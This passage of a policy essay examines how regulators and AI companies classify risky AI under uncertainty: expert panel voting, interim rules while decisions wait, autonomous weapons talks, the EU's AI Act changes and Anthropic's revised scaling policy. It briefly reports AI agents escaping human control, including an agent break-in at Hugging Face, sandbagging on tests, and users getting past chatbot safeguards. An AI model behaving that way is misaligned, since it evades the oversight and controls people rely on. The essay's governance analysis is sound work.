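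Suppose 25 members think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous and 35 think the chance is 1%. The average is about 9%, well above the 4.8% line, but an alert would fail by 25 votes to 35. The 25 could still request the company's test results. Requiring fewer votes for a request makes sense because an unnecessary request does little harm.

By the same reasoning, requiring a majority looks too strict for an alert. A wrong alert creates up to two weeks' work for the AI Office and some worry for the company, while a missed one could leave a dangerous model without the strictest duties. The European Commission justified the majority requirement by citing the possible consequences for the provider, but the provider faces those only if the AI Office decides to act. A better reason for the requirement is that officials might stop paying attention if a minority sent alerts every month.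 A threshold of a third, as for information requests, would still require 20 experts to agree.

The panel has had little time to use these powers. At a special meeting on 9 October, it discussed incidents in which AI models had escaped human control. It then contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to late November mentions no qualified alert.

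### Recording the people who disagreed

The regulation on the panel has no provision for dissenting opinions. It leaves voting to the panel's own rules of procedure, which may include a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects in time. The AI Office must publish the panel's opinions, except for confidential material, but it doesn't have to publish how many members disagreed or why, so an official reading an opinion may not learn whether the vote was 31 to 29 or unanimous.

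Other bodies disclose more about disagreement among their experts. IARC seeks broad agreement, not necessarily unanimity. If its scientists differ significantly, its rules provide for a summary of each interpretation and how much support it had. EFSA reported that all but one of the national experts who reviewed glyphosate agreed with its conclusion. When IARC's advisers listed agents to review, they noted in a footnote that a minority opposed including obesity because it is not an outside exposure. That objection was about the scheme's scope, so studies of obesity could not have resolved it.

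The International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes disagreements in its main text. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts consider loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Reporting these views separately is more honest than presenting a compromise that nobody believes, but the result is hard for a regulator to use because the report doesn't give the number of experts in each group or the probabilities they assign. If the three positions were converted to probabilities, they could justify permitting, deferring a decision on, or forbidding the same system.

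The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI published its first brief in September 2026, on a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. All 40 members can probably accept this wording. It rules out a common misreading of "we don't know", but it doesn't show whether the members would put the chance of a severe loss of control at 1% or 40%.

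Publishing each member's estimate, without names if necessary, would let officials choose a pooling method openly and check later whose estimates had been better.

### How many objections should be enough?

If panel members agree on how bad it is to wrongly permit or wrongly forbid a capability, a majority vote is the same as comparing their median risk estimate with the threshold. One extreme member can't change the result much, but the vote ignores how worried the minority is. Requiring consensus avoids that problem only if it is clear which decision needs it. If a ban requires unanimity, one sceptic can block it, and if an approval does, one worried member can block it.

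The table compares different numbers of objections, using invented figures. Ten experts judge each program independently. Each objects to a dangerous program 70% of the time and to a harmless one 20% of the time. One program in ten is dangerous. As before, L = 20 and B = 1.

| Objections needed to forbid | Dangerous programs permitted | Harmless programs forbidden | Average cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
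| 1 | Almost none | 89% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 32% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 5% | 3% | 0.12 |
| 6 (a majority) | 15% | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 97% | Almost none | 1.94 |

The best rule is to block a capability when at least five experts, half the panel, object, rather than to require a majority. If L were 100, the best threshold would be four. But real experts read the same papers and talk to one another, so their votes aren't independent, and ten experts who all rely on the same flawed test are not much better than one.

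Votes also mix facts with values. Two experts who both put the danger at 3% will vote differently if one thinks wrongly permitting the program is 20 times as bad as wrongly forbidding it and the other thinks it is 50 times as bad. Anyone who saw only their votes would conclude that they disagree about the science. It is better to ask scientists for probabilities and leave L and B to someone the public can hold responsible, such as a minister. IARC comes close to this by classifying the evidence and leaving the rules to governments.

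### Experts with something to gain

An expert with a stake in the result can distort some combined estimates more than others. Suppose nine panel members put the danger at 6% and a tenth, who hopes to work for the developer, reports 0.0001%. The average is 5.4% and the median 6%, so the regulator should still forbid the program, but the geometric mean of the odds falls to 2.1%, below the 4.8% line. The average is more sensitive than the geometric mean to very high estimates. If nine members say 1% and a campaigner says 99%, the average is about 11%, the geometric mean is 2.5%, and the median is 1%. Where conflicts of interest are common, the median is the safest of the three, though an honest expert who has noticed something the others missed also has little effect on it.

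To limit conflicts of interest, the EU bars members of its scientific panel from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one during their term. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) defines a conflict as any interest that could compromise an expert's independence or reasonably appear to. Applicants had to declare their current investments and any jobs, consultancy and research funding from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), from an Irish civil liberties group, praised the draft rules for selecting only experts without conflicts. Someone who left an AI company a month before applying can still join if they declare it. A stricter rule would exclude many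 of the people who know most about how the companies test their models.

IARC can invite scientists with conflicts of interest to share their knowledge with a working group, but they may not take part in the evaluation. An AI panel could treat company staff the same way, letting them explain a test and then asking them to leave before the vote.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that criticises IARC, argues that scientists' past publications create conflicts of interest, as money does. This point is reasonable, because someone who has argued for years that a chemical causes cancer, or that AI could destroy humanity, would find it embarrassing to vote the other way. But excluding everyone who has published on a question would leave a panel of people who know little about it. Panels can instead include people known to disagree and publish the reasons on each side.

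Few people have the relevant expertise, so the same experts may also sit on several panels. Bengio is a member of the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel and leads the International AI Safety Report. If all three bodies warn about the same danger, a regulator should not count their warnings as three independent opinions.

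## What happens to a case while it is undecided?

When a panel's estimate of danger falls in the deferral band, the regulator waits for more evidence. In the meantime, the university lab's staff either may run its protein program or may not. Every deferral therefore carries an interim rule, which is the treatment a case receives while its classification is undecided. Regulators don't always write that rule down, and when they don't, the case keeps whatever treatment it had before anyone raised the question. For a new technology, that usually means anyone may use it.

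The table compares seven ways of leaving a case open. The last comes from US drug law, where a temporary class has already become permanent.

| Form of deferral | Allowed meanwhile | Who must show what | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding list (Anthropic, 2024) | Release, with the safeguards that other capabilities require | The company tests, but has no threshold to compare the results with | When the company rewrites its policy |
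| Postponed duties (EU, 2026) | Sale without the high-risk duties | Nobody, until the duties start | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Ruling on request (South Korea) | Not specified | The company describes its system, and the ministry classifies it | 30 days, or 60 with an extension |
| Regulatory sandbox (EU) | Testing under an agreed plan | The company reports to the authority | At the end of the agreed period |
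| Ban until consensus (2025 statement) | No development of superintelligence | Those who want to build it must convince scientists and the public | No date |
| Treaty talks (autonomous weapons) | Whatever the existing law of war allows | Those who want new rules must convince every state | 2028, unless states extend the talks |
| Temporary scheduling (US drug law) | Licensed research only | The government must find an imminent hazard | Two or three years, unless Congress acts |

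### Holding lists

A holding list names capabilities that may be dangerous but sets no level at which they would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 policy listed one, cyber operations, which included finding chains of unknown software flaws and writing complex malware. The company promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and work out a threshold in a later version of the policy. It sensibly reasoned that the same skills help people who defend networks, so a stricter standard might turn out to be unnecessary.

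OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar group, called Research Categories. One of them is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Anthropic's interim rule did not require extra safeguards just because a model became much better at hacking. For more than a year, the company published cyber test results for new models without a threshold to compare them with. It decided on safeguards in June 2026, putting filters on Fable and limiting who may use Mythos.

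A threshold written in 2024 would have been a guess, so the list was probably better than a made-up number. But outsiders couldn't tell when the waiting should end or what result would end it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem across the industry. It scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, and some had weakened commitments between versions without explaining why. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but this is hard to enforce when the framework doesn't set a threshold.

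### The EU's late guidance

The European Commission was required to give companies guidelines on the high-risk class by 2 February 2026, six months before the duties for that class were to start. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft on 19 May. More than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and technical standards were missing. The EU then amended the rules, moving the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

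Until then, a company that sells the program for ranking job applicants doesn't have to manage its risks as the AI Act will require. The Act's prohibitions and the laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. But an applicant whom the program wrongly rejects in early 2027 can't complain that the seller skipped the Act's checks, because the Act did not yet require them.

Some of this leniency will continue after the delay ends. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have to comply eventually. If the seller launches the ranking program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without ever meeting the new requirements, while a rival that launches an identical program in January 2028 has to meet all of them.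 The postponement therefore settles some cases permanently and gives companies a reason to launch before the duties start.

The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. That was the better choice, because otherwise the Commission, which was late with the guidance, would also have decided when the guidance was ready. A fixed date doesn't guarantee that the guidance will be ready, though.

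### Asking for an answer

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. A company must check before launch whether its system belongs in this class, and under Article 33 it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. The ministry can consult a committee of specialists. The Act's enforcement decree gives the ministry 30 days to reply, which it can extend by another 30.

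This would let the seller of the CV database that sorts results by relevance, which was hard to classify under the EU's draft guidelines, get an official answer within two months instead of relying on its own judgment. Similarly, under MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence, a technical body would have to answer scientists' questions about which research is restricted.

Article 33 has no rule on whether a company may sell its system while it waits for the ministry's reply. This matters little at present, because the ministry has promised not to impose fines during at least the first year, but it could matter a lot later. A company that may sell while it waits has no reason to hurry the ministry, and one that may not would lose sales by asking. Companies that expect an unwelcome answer also have little reason to ask.

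A ruling works best when the doubt is about what the words mean. The ministry can decide whether a searchable database "evaluates" applicants, but it can't find out from a company's paperwork whether a protein program can design a dangerous virus. When evidence is missing, a regulatory sandbox is more useful. This is a supervised trial in which a company develops or tests a system under a plan agreed with an authority.

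The AI Act requires every EU member state to set up at least one sandbox. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith doesn't have to pay fines for breaking the Act during the trial, but it is still liable for any damage it causes. The authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use to show that its system complies.

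A sandbox could compare the CV program's rankings with recruiters' choices for a few hundred applicants. Even a failed trial would provide some information. Sandboxes work only when any harms are small and visible enough to catch in time, so they suit hiring software much better than the design of viruses.

### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Under the proposal, development would stay prohibited until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

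Under the statement, the strict rule applies while the question is undecided, and those who want to build superintelligence have to make the case for it. The statement is a petition with no legal force, and it omits details a law would need, such as who measures the consensus. If 80 of 100 specialists thought a project was safe and 20 thought it might kill everyone, some people would call that broad agreement and others would not. Scientists would also have to agree on the safety of something nobody has built, so they would depend on theory and tests of weaker systems.

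How much such a ban would prevent depends on when superintelligence becomes possible, and experts disagree about that too. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports an estimate of one to ten years from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who says today's AI is nowhere near general human abilities. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would stop nothing for a long time, so people who share her view have little to lose from it. They have more reason to worry about how a law would classify the precursors of superintelligence.

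Requiring consensus to change an interim rule favours whoever prefers that rule. Under the statement, a minority of worried scientists could keep the ban in place. In the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, the interim rule is permissive, so requiring consensus has favoured those who oppose restrictions.

### Autonomous weapons: talking since 2014

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. In 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold expert meetings on the subject. The convention, a 1980 treaty that already covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, has 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

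The parties have used that rule before to put off a decision. Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reported that their review conference five years ago ended with an agreement only to keep talking. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

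#### Two tiers

The experts worked with two tiers: weapons that nobody may use and weapons that states may use within limits. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from that December, shows the tiers before the final changes. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon that can't comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war. It also prohibits using one whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires.

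Other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The recommendations are for states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. States should also be able to switch the weapon off in time, and should stop it from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement.

States disagree about where the top tier begins. The draft would ban little that the law of war doesn't already forbid. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In January, a delegation asked to prohibit systems that don't allow meaningful human control, according to the *CCW Report* by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

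Suppose a drone searches a village for people carrying rifles. The ICRC would prohibit it because it targets people. Under the December draft, the drone would be unlawful if it couldn't tell fighters from farmers well enough. If it could, the draft would only recommend against it, since one of the draft's measures is to use such weapons only against military objects.

Russia rejects any new tier. Its delegate says he sees no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 planning meeting. He adds that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

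#### Which weapons count at all

The states also argued about the definition, which some wanted to base on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The final version depends on what a system "is capable of", and according to an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair put on record that the proposals about purpose had failed. This version seems to include a ship's gun that normally waits for a sailor's approval but has a fully automatic mode, which a definition based on usual function might leave out. The EU's AI Act mostly makes the opposite choice, because its high-risk list depends on the provider's intended purpose.

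The boundary still depends on fine distinctions in places. A weapon apparently falls outside the definition if officers pick out a particular enemy formation and the weapon attacks only that. It falls inside if they choose a category, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which tanks to attack. If a commander marks "the column on the northern road", the weapon could fall on either side, depending on how well he knows what is in the column.

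The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, but the states still disagreed about much of its effect. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that each "must" restates duties a state already has, and that human control need not mean constant direct control. It also insisted that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

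#### The November conference

Hopes were higher before the review conference in Geneva. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft treaty in 2027, while the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October, 163 countries backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A year earlier, the General Assembly had only asked the treaty's parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations".

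The conference ran from 16 November until after four in the morning on 21 November. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The expert group may recommend whether the result should be binding. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that the next talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*), a question the experts had been discussing for years.

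In the meantime, existing humanitarian law applies, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In practice, each state judges its own weapons. The December draft asks states to carry out legal reviews but only encourages them to share their practices, so no state has to prove to others that its weapons are lawful. A state that is content with this can keep it in place by withholding consent, without having to persuade anyone.

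The harm caused by the delay so far is hard to measure. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes these weapons as already in use and spreading fast. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), however, reports activists as saying that drones able to strike targets independently have been deployed in a few conflict zones but not widely. Armies rarely reveal how much a person was involved in a given strike, so both accounts could be roughly right.

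The years of talks gave the states a shared definition and a list of precautions, which they lacked in 2014. But further discussion can't resolve what remains, because Russia and Austria disagree about whether there should be new rules, and Austria told the planning meeting that another mandate just to deliberate would settle nothing. States that want binding rules could leave the consensus forum and write their own treaty, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty can set a clear boundary, but it doesn't bind the states most likely to cross it. The United States, Russia and China have never joined either of the earlier treaties.

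### A temporary class that became permanent

US drug law allows interim bans. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can put a substance in Schedule I, the strictest class, for two years if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. It can add a third year while it works on a permanent decision. A temporary order doesn't need the full scientific and medical evaluation that a permanent one does.

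In February 2018 the DEA used this power on a family of chemicals related to fentanyl, an opioid behind many overdose deaths. Illegal manufacturers had been avoiding the law by making small changes to the fentanyl molecule. The order covered every substance that differs from fentanyl in certain listed ways, including ones nobody had yet made. Prosecutors then only had to show that a variant's structure fitted the description, whereas before they usually had to prove that it was substantially similar to a drug already on the schedules.

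The order was due to lapse in February 2020, but Congress extended it repeatedly, sometimes for only a few weeks. The temporary rule lasted almost seven and a half years, until the HALT Fentanyl Act made the classification permanent in July 2025.

Some evidence emerged during the wait. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that law enforcement's encounters with these variants had fallen by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. This suggests the ban deterred manufacturers, though China introduced a similar ban in May 2019, which may explain part of the drop. The figures don't measure how dangerous each substance is, and scientists had tested only a small fraction of them. Some researchers and civil rights groups objected that the class could include harmless substances or even useful medicines, and that the licence needed to study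 a Schedule I drug made it harder to find out. The 2025 law simplified the licensing but still banned the whole class.

The expiry dates didn't lead to a new review of the evidence either. Letting the order lapse would have made new variants easier to sell, and few members of Congress would have wanted to answer for that, so extending it was always the easier vote.

### When waiting is worth it

The protein program can illustrate when waiting is worthwhile. If the losses are the same as before (20 for wrongly permitting it, 1 for wrongly forbidding it) and the program has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a regulator who had to choose today would forbid it, at an expected loss of 0.9.

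Suppose instead that the regulator spends a fifth of the program's useful life waiting for evidence, and that harm builds up evenly over time. If good evidence arrives, the regulator decides correctly from then on. Otherwise, the interim rule continues.

| Chance that evidence arrives | Expected loss if use is allowed meanwhile | Expected loss if use is forbidden meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
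| 50% | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.90 |

If the program is banned in the meantime, waiting is never worse than forbidding it today. If use is allowed in the meantime, waiting is better than forbidding it today only when the chance of getting evidence is above about 69%. For a program with just a 2% chance of being dangerous, the best immediate choice is to permit it, and waiting under a ban is better than that only if the chance of evidence is above about 74%. A regulator can therefore defer fairly safely when the interim rule matches the decision it would make today, but otherwise it needs good reason to expect an answer.

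A deadline changes the calculation if it forces a decision. If the regulator allows, during the wait, the program with a 10% chance of danger but must make its best guess at the end, with or without new evidence, the required chance of evidence falls from 69% to about 31%. The EU's dates come close to forcing a decision because the strict duties start automatically, apart from the exemption for older systems. The date for the weapons talks doesn't force one, because existing law continues to apply if the parties still disagree in 2028.

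The table also assumes that a regulator can stop the harm once it knows better. If the lab publishes its program for anyone to download, the whole risk is present from the first day. Allowing use "for now" is then the same as permitting it for good, so the regulator should decide as carefully as if the decision were final.

Whether evidence arrives depends a lot on who has it and whether they like the interim rule. While Anthropic had no threshold for cyber operations, it ran the tests, chose when to set one and could still release its models, so nothing outside the company pushed it to decide. A start-up in a sandbox, by contrast, can't sell freely until the trial ends, so it has a strong reason to hand over the test results that the authority needs. But a strict interim rule can also make evidence harder to gather. In the fentanyl case, the researchers who might have found the harmless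 substances needed a Schedule I licence before they could start looking.

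## When and how is a classification changed?

The fentanyl class became permanent more or less by default. Changing a classification on purpose takes somebody with the power to do it and something that prompts them to act. The changes in this table had quite different causes:

| Change | What prompted it | Who decided | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty lists Novichok nerve agents | A poisoning in England in 2018 | The treaty's member states | 27 months |
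| The EU bans AI systems that make sexual images without consent | A scandal over a chatbot | Parliament and the Council | 11 months |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Unclear test results, and inaction by governments and rivals | The company | Two and a half years after its first policy |
| The US restricts Claude Fable 5 | A report that users could get round its safeguards | The Commerce Secretary | Three days after release |
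| The US lifts the restrictions | A new filter and promises from Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary | 18 days |

None of these changes seems to have started with a scheduled review, though many schemes require one. The EU's AI Act calls for a yearly review, and the UK bill on superintelligence would require one at least every six months.

### What the European Commission can change by itself

The European Commission can amend parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, without new legislation. It can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III or remove them, change the four conditions under which a listed system is not classed as high-risk, and adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models, for example to keep it from covering ordinary models. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within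 three months. Either can extend that period by three months.

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls in one of the eight areas already listed and poses at least as much risk as the systems already there, according to the text of the Act reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*. The Commission's draft guidelines leave the tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker out of the high-risk class. Employment is a listed area, so the Commission could add the tool if it found it as risky as the ones employers use. It couldn't add the university lab's protein program, because no area covers biology or weapons. Only Parliament and the Council can create a new area. The Commission must report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether they should, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*.

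Removing a use from the list is harder than adding one. The use must no longer pose any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and removing it must not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. Suppose the Commission scored risk from 0 to 10, the lowest score on the list were 6, and any score above 2 counted as significant. A new use would need at least a 6 to be added, but a listed use would have to fall to 2 or below to be removed. A score of 4 would therefore be too low to add a new use but too high to remove a listed one.

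Some gap between the two tests makes sense. Companies have to set up or dismantle compliance work with each change, and a regulator that reacted to every small shift in the evidence would keep moving systems back and forth. With the losses used earlier for the protein program (20 for wrongly permitting it, 1 for wrongly forbidding it), the threshold is a 4.8% chance of danger. If each change of class adds a loss of 0.5, the regulator should start restricting the program above about 7.1% and stop below about 2.4%.

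Evidence about a listed system is also hard to interpret. If the program that ranks job applicants causes no discrimination in its first five years under the high-risk duties, that may be because the duties worked. But the EU's gap looks wider than either reason supports, because the Act counts a system's benefits among the criteria for judging its risk, while the condition on overall protection does not take them into account.

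The rules for changing the exit conditions also favor protection. The Commission may add a condition if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete one if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Even if an audit found the ranking program fairer than human recruiters, a new condition would not exempt it, because the Commission can't change the rule that profiling always makes a listed system high-risk.

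In 2026 Parliament and the Council themselves loosened the classification through legislation. The July amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component, took machinery out of most of the Act, and told the Commission to put equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Euronews (2026) reported that manufacturers welcomed the narrower high-risk class and consumer advocates were suspicious of it. The European Union justified the new definition by saying the old one was unclear and risked covering more than it should. That is a reasonable argument about wording, but the amendments cite no data on which products had harmed people.

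### The ban that a scandal produced

Delegated acts can't add a prohibition, so adding one requires full legislation. The Digital Omnibus contained no new prohibition when the Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In late December xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature, and within days users were making realistic sexual images of real women and girls. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports an estimate by AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, that users generated at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January.

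xAI restricted the feature, first to paying subscribers and then for everyone in places where such images are illegal, but AI Forensics found that users could still get round the restrictions. France and Spain pushed for a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without one. The Council added the ban to its position on 10 March, and Parliament followed the next day. The Commission meanwhile confirmed that existing EU law did not ban AI systems able to produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

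There was little evidence of how common the images were, because 6,700 is one group's estimate for one tool over two days. But the legislators were not trying to settle that question. Few people defend making such images, so it was enough to know that a widely available system produced them, that the company's restrictions did not always stop it, and that the law had a gap.

The annual review played little part. The Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline for reviewing the prohibitions. A Portuguese government notice, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), announced the report on 5 June, almost three months after Parliament and the Council had taken up the ban. The review of the high-risk list has had even less evidence to draw on, because the high-risk duties haven't started.

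Because the EU acted quickly, the boundary is also still unsettled. The ban is already in force, but the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### A list with a catch-all behind it

When Grok's image feature appeared, the AI Act had no catch-all clause, so it prohibited only the practices described in Article 5. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by combining its lists with a catch-all clause.

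The convention's three schedules list chemicals and determine what states have to declare and what inspectors check. The prohibition is much wider and covers any toxic chemical, listed or not, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because industry uses it so widely, but a state that fills a bomb with chlorine breaks the convention.

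In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list it, but using it was already illegal. In November 2019 the member states agreed to amend the schedules for the first time, adding Novichoks and a group of carbamate nerve agents. The change took effect in June 2020.

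The delay therefore left a gap in oversight but not in the prohibition. Before 2020, inspectors had no routine reason to ask about Novichoks. Since then, states have had to declare any they make, and these count towards the one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that a state may hold.

The catch-all works partly because the amount of a chemical is evidence of its purpose. A few grams of nerve agent may be for testing gas masks, but nobody needs ten tonnes for that. A copy of the protein program looks the same whether its owner wants to make a vaccine or a toxin, so a clause about purposes would be harder to enforce. The EU's ban on sexual images suggests one way to deal with this, because it can also depend on whether a system's safeguards are adequate, which an authority can test without knowing anyone's intentions.

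### How Anthropic's policy changed

A company can rewrite its own scheme much more easily than states can amend a treaty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, for example in biology, the company would need stricter safeguards, and it undertook not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without them. The changelog that Anthropic (2026) publishes shows how the policy developed:

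| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and two AI-research thresholds instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers attacks by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause, and one AI-research threshold instead of two |
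| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer AI-research threshold, and a statement that the company may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

A later version, in force since July, contains the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress that Cotra analysed.

#### The "zone of ambiguity"

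If-then commitments need a clear condition. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

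Anthropic could handle this ambiguity inside the company by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But in 2023 it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would also give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act, and uncertainty about whether a model has crossed the threshold is a weak argument for regulating a whole industry.

The company also made the change because governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation, and because the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND had concluded that its highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, was not currently achievable.

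#### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections. Protection against theft by foreign states, which an earlier version required at higher levels, is now only a recommendation for the industry.

Two kinds of document partly replace the old commitment. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals, such as developing a better method of attacking its own systems to find weaknesses, and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report assessing the overall risk from its models. Anthropic can now conclude in a report that the risk is too high and release a model anyway, as long as it explains why.

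#### Did the limits move because models reached them?

The dates support the critics' suspicion. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released its first ASL-3 model. Version 3.0 removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after the company struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. It also removed the accompanying requirement to make an affirmative case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

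The April clarification is harder to judge. Version 3.0 drew the line at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, but version 3.1 defines it as doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. Cotra estimates that this would require researchers to become several times as productive. If the line were doubled productivity, the fourfold gain that Anthropic employees reported in March would probably have put the company past it. The original wording fits the version 3.1 definition better, so the clarification was fair, but it also resolved the ambiguity in the way that was easier for the company.

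Anthropic says the old design created bad incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Anthropic also says that slowing down alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI that gives their own views, agree that this collective problem is real.

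Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable warning to the rest of the world, which a report can't match. They became more positive after considering what else Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the commitment and actually paused, which would mean falling behind its competitors.
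- It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause. Since the second version, the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. To use the clause, the company would have had an incentive to argue that its own model added little risk, even if that was false.
- It could drop the commitment and say why, as it did.

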